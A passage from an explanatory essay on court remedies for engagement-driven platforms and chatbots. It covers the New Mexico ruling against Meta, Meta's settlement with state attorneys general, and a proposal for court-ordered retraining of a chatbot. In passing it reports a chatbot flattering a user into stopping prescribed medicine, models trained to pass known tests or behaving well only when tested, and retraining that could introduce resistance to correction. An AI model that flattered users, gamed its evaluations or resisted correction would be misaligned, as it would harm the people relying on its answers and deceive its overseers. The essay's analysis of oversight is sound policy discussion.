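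Even so, Biedscheid refused the state's request to redesign the recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*. News From The States reports that he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons he could not order changes to the algorithm, infinite scrolling or autoplay. The type of order he could make was also limited to ongoing harms and highly probable risks, as IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* explains.

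A New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a five-year fund. He also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. Meta said it would appeal.

The ruling is discouraging for anyone who wants a court to change what a system is rewarded for, because the state had proved a great deal about the objective and a less harmful alternative. A chatbot's developer would have a weaker Section 230 defence than Meta but could still make the free-speech argument.

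### The Meta settlement

Twenty days later, Meta settled with more than 50 state and territorial attorneys general, ending a trial in Oakland that had begun the week before. Meta denied wrongdoing. It will pay the states about $12 billion, plus roughly $5 billion if its main rivals accept similar obligations (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

The settlement needed a judge's approval because the parties wanted it entered as a consent judgment, a court order whose terms both sides have agreed to. Under the legal standard cited in the state attorneys general and Meta's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the agreement must be fair, reasonable and lawful. Judge Gonzalez Rogers received the document at 6 a.m. on 26 August and entered the judgment later that day, according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook,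 Instagram use* (2026). She was concerned about ways around the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't monitor their accounts, but she declined to prolong the case "for a tweak". States outside that lawsuit need their own judgments. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* notes that no state gets a guaranteed payment until a court has entered one.

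The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) summarizes the terms for users under 18. These are the ones closest to the question of engagement:

| Subject | Default for teenagers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook | A parent |
| Night use | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. | A parent |
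| Likes and reactions | Counts hidden | A parent |
| Order of posts | Personalized by Meta's algorithm | The teenager, who can choose a non-personalized feed |

If the rivals agree to similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

None of the terms in California's summary limits what the ranking system may be trained to maximize. *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*, from Georgetown University's Knight-Georgetown Institute, also concludes that the settlement leaves the algorithmic feed "largely untouched". Meta only has to remind teenagers four times a year that they can choose a chronological feed. The institute notes that a similar option in the European Union has produced no measurable improvement in young people's satisfaction or wellbeing.

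Few teenagers are likely to choose the other feed. Meta's internal data showed that fewer than 2% of young users had adopted some of its safety tools, and that fewer than 1% of young users in the United States were enrolled in parental supervision. The same reluctance to change settings should make the time limit more effective, because few parents will lift it. Defaults matter more than options here, and the settlement sets defaults only for the amount of use. The feed's objective changes only if a teenager chooses the other feed.

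The time limit should matter most to the heaviest users. According to Meta's data in the New Mexico case, the 1% of the state's teenagers who spent the most time on Facebook used it for at least 290 minutes a day. A two-hour limit would cut that by at least 170 minutes. A teenager who spends an hour a day would see no difference, and Meta could still train its algorithm to turn that hour into two. Once a teenager reaches the limit, though, a more engaging feed can't add time that day. The limit therefore weakens Meta's incentive to maximize engagement without changing the algorithm's objective.

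An independent auditor will check compliance. Bansal and Hendrix report that the auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data, and internal documents and communications. That access is enough to find out what the ranking system maximizes. But the auditor will assess whether Meta has carried out the agreed terms, and without a term on the objective, the auditor has nothing to compare the objective with. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. The public will see only non-confidential summaries.

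### Why the parties may have chosen limits on use

The joint motion says that lawyers and technical experts negotiated for more than two years, but it doesn't explain why they chose limits on use. One likely reason is that a time limit is easy to check. An auditor can compare a teenager's logged time with the two-hour limit, and the comparison will mean the same thing in five years. A ranking system may combine many models that engineers keep changing, so a term written for the current reward could soon be out of date.

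The states also had reason to doubt they would win more at trial, since Biedscheid had just refused to order changes to the algorithms. A company can agree to terms that a government might be unable to impose. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports the criticism that some of the terms would violate the First Amendment if a statute required them. A term on the algorithms' objective would probably have attracted the same criticism, and Meta had less reason to accept one.

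Meta's ranking system serves adults as well as teenagers, and the company earns money from the attention it holds. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company designed its products around how often and how long people used them. He said Meta would earn nothing from people who stopped using them (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). A time limit for teenagers somewhat reduces that attention but lets Meta keep the same objective for everyone.

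Competition probably mattered too. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers who are restricted on one app move to another, and urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. Part of Meta's payment, possibly billions of dollars, depends on whether its rivals accept "substantively equivalent obligations". It is easy to check whether TikTok has a one-hour limit, but it would be much harder to decide whether two companies' ranking objectives were equivalent.

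### Comparing rules on objectives, features and outputs

| Rule applies to | Example | Ease of checking | Likely evasion | Harm it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | No reward for prolonging conversations | Hard without internal records | Rewarding a correlated measure, or choosing releases by time spent | A tendency that affects every user, including harms nobody has listed |
| Feature | A two-hour limit | Easy | A false age, a second account or another app | Harm from the amount or timing of use |
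| Output | No encouragement to stop prescribed medicine | Fairly easy with test conversations | Training the model to pass the known tests | The specific harms in the rule |

A two-hour limit would not protect the man with the tablets, because one bad answer was enough to harm him. A rule on outputs would suit his case better, because a regulator could write it in a sentence and test it with a few thousand prompts. But regulators would need separate rules for the patient who wants to skip an operation and the investor who wants to borrow against a house. A rule against rewarding a system for agreeing with users could reduce bad answers in all three cases, if someone could enforce it.

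The evasions also differ in how easily a regulator can discover them. A teenager's second account leaves traces that the platform can look for, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that Meta will have to detect attempts to get around the limits. A substitute reward leaves no trace outside the developer's records. Penalties also matter. The day before the settlement, the states showed jurors a 2023 slide deck about Meta's response to government regulation. According to Daily Journal, one slide read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." A company that thinks this way will compare the likely fine with the revenue from a forbidden objective, and a regulator will be less likely to detect that objective than a missing time limit.

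For now, regulators would probably do best to set rules for outputs and features, and to use evidence about the objective to explain repeated failures. If a chatbot fails a test for medical flattery, its developer could have to disclose the reward signals and show which one caused the failure. That would limit the expensive audit to models that had failed a test. This approach would miss models that behaved well only in tests, so a regulator would also need to sample real conversations.

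### Ordering a developer to retrain a model

A court that found a training objective defective could order the developer to retrain the model. The nearest precedents are orders to delete models. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos. Deletion is comparatively simple to describe and check, but a retraining order must specify a new objective. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65 requires an injunction to "state its terms specifically", so an order to "train for users' wellbeing" would be too vague to enforce.

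*Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) covers remedies in lawsuits over social media and chatbots. The report is a joint project of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the University of Southern California's Neely Center and Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization that brings cases against technology companies. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says the report draws on a review of nearly 100 earlier remedies. Its framework combines harm prevention, which changes how a company designs and deploys a product; harm mitigation, which helps users avoid or respond to harm; and governance, which provides the oversight and measurement to check that a remedy works.

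Retraining is a form of prevention. In the case of the man with the tablets, a judge might order the developer to restart from the checkpoint saved before it raised the approval weight, and to keep that weight at or below 0.4. During retraining, the developer could restore the previous model, as OpenAI did in April 2025, and warn people who had asked about stopping medicine. An independent expert would then test the retrained model.

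The order should limit how often the model flatters as well as the approval weight. Otherwise the developer could cut the weight and teach the same flattery through another signal or through reused training examples. If a model trained at a weight of 0.4 should flatter 8% of the time, the expert could write 1,000 new medical prompts and pass only models that flatter on at most 10% of them. A model with a true rate of 8% would almost always pass, while one with a true rate of 12% would pass only about 3% of the time. The expert would have to keep the prompts secret and write new ones for each attempt, because otherwise the developer could train its model to pass those prompts.

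USC Marshall quotes Ravi Iyer, a co-author of the framework, as hoping that courts will make companies compete on whether their products improve people's lives, "not just whether they keep people engaged". That is a good aim for a company, but a judge would struggle to turn it into an order because there is no agreed way to measure a better life. An order of "no more than 10% on these prompts" is much less ambitious. It also intrudes less on the developer's other choices, which should make it easier to defend on appeal.

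Retraining would still change the model for millions of people who were not in court, some of whom preferred the old one. It could also introduce new faults, such as resistance to correction. A judge should ask for tests of usefulness as well as flattery before the retrained model replaces the old one, and should consider a smaller remedy if it would work as well. For example, if flattery occurs almost entirely in one optional personality, it might be enough to withdraw that personality and any training examples it produced.

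The order also has to cover later models. GPT-5.5 picked up the goblin habit because it was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. An appeal can take longer than a chatbot model stays in use, so if the order named only the model that answered the man, the developer might replace it before the appeal ended and train its successor with the same weight of 0.8.
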